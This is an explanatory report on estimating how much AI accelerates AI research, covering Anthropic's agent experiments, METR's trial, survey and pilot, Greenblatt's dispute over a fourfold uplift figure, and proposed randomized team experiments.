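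In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score ran from a floor, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, the researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents about 79%.

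The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. But the comparison was uneven, since the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment is good evidence that AI can carry out a research project with a clear score, but it doesn't show how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

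Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions, from January to March 2026, when a researcher had taken a detour while investigating a problem. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% the following April.

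Those percentages overstate how often the models improve on researchers' decisions, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% overall. Nobody knows the real mix, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone.

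The report also gives an example of how a gain in one part of the work can speed up overall progress by less. Claude was writing code faster than people could review it, so human review became a new bottleneck.

### What developers report and what a trial found

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time, so their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

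The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. METR called it a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and the models have changed enormously since. But it still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the results were unreliable because so many developers refused to work without AI.

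Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in value, across three different questions, were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

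Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish 40 hours' worth of ordinary work in 30 hours, then spends the other 10 hours of the week on a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so AI has tripled the researcher's speed. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as 10 hours of ordinary work, the value of the week's output has risen from 40 hours' worth to 50, a factor of 1.25. A case in Anthropic's report could mislead in the same way. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but without AI nobody would have spent four years on them.

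The survey probably overstates the gains even in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one case, and even there it suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value.

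| Who reported it | When | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI at Anthropic | Before Mythos | Productivity gain | 2 times (mean over 3) |
| 130 people on Anthropic's research teams | March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | 4 times |
| 349 technical workers, mostly outside AI companies | February to April 2026 | Speed | 3 times |
| The same 349 people | February to April 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times |
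| Anthropic staff, informally | By November 2026 | Uplift from internal models | 12 times |

The figures for heavy users come from a thread, quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, whose author suspected that they were inflated. Inflated reports can still show a trend. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor in March and in the autumn, the rise from 4 to 12 would still mean that AI's help had tripled. But the later figure is informal, and nobody knows whether the same people were asked or whether the question was the same.

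### The dispute over a fourfold gain

Greenblatt objected in April 2026 to the way Anthropic had presented the fourfold figure from its March poll. The company said that it took the result seriously and that it matched its own experience, but it published almost nothing about how it had run the poll. Greenblatt pointed out that "productivity uplift" could mean at least four things:

- *Faster people:* AI is as useful as having everyone at the company work four times as fast at everything. This is researcher uplift.
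- *More people:* AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less.
- *The same work without AI:* last week's tasks would have taken four times as long by hand. This includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy.
- *Share of the work:* AI does three-quarters of the work, by some measure such as lines of code.

Someone answering a quick poll could mean any of these. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the extra tasks. The company later said the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower than 4, partly because respondents might not have thought carefully about these distinctions.

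Greenblatt's guess was much lower, at 1.55. He thought well-informed people at Anthropic who had considered the question in detail would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, a true fourfold uplift would already make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If he believed the uplift was that large, his median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. His forecast for AI that matches people at AI research would move from five years away to 2.5 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought.

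He also disputed how Anthropic converted uplift into overall progress. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if that uplift was 4. Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3, and he understood that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. For his formula to give 40, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which would make research depend on chips even more than in the most pessimistic case he considered plausible. Anthropic hadn't published the model behind its estimate. With that estimate, the company could treat an uplift of 5 as safely below its threshold when, by Greenblatt's formula, it had almost reached it.

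The November estimates were higher than Greenblatt had expected. According to Mowshowitz, he had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, whereas METR's main estimate was 1.9. He then helped Cotra with the modelling for the post in which she estimated an uplift of about 10. His own formula converts an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 into an uplift of 3.7, close to the level he had said would radically shorten his forecasts. This doesn't show that the staff were right in March, since Anthropic's models improved a good deal between then and October. He may have been right to doubt the poll but underestimated how fast the uplift would grow.

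Better surveys would help. Greenblatt would rather survey a few employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample who don't. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased about the gains than the people doing the work.

### Experiments that would settle it

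Randomized experiments don't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot from November. Participants all tried to make the same script run faster, one that further trains an existing model. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

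Because everybody had some AI, the pilot avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. Everybody also had the same task, so nobody could inflate the result by taking on easy extra work. But making code run faster is the kind of easily scored task at which AI is strongest. The gain of 1.8 might be much smaller on a project where the researcher must first decide what to try. The pilot also compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

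To measure AI's full effect, a company could withhold AI from some randomly chosen teams for a month and compare their progress with that of other teams. If AI makes teams four times as fast, each team without it would lose about three-quarters of the work it could have done that month. The estimate might also be too high or too low. People who haven't written code by hand for a year would be slower than they were before AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. But they would still be using software that AI had written earlier and getting help from colleagues who had AI, which would understate the benefit.

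Whenever a company has a new internal model, it could give the model to a random half of its research teams and to the rest a month later. The delay would disrupt research very little, and comparing the two groups would show whether the new model makes research more productive than the last one did. Judges who don't know which teams had the new model could rate the results. But if a typical team's output differs from the average by half, the company would need about 44 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% gain.

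Varying compute at the same time would help resolve the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR. Half the teams in each group would get twice their usual compute for experiments. If the new model raised output by 30% with the usual compute but by 60% with twice as much, a shortage of compute would be holding back AI's contribution. If it raised output by 30% either way, AI and compute would be making separate contributions that multiply together, as Greenblatt's formula assumes. The company could then combine these effects with its records of how much its models had improved and its research compute had grown over the year to estimate how much of the acceleration came from each.
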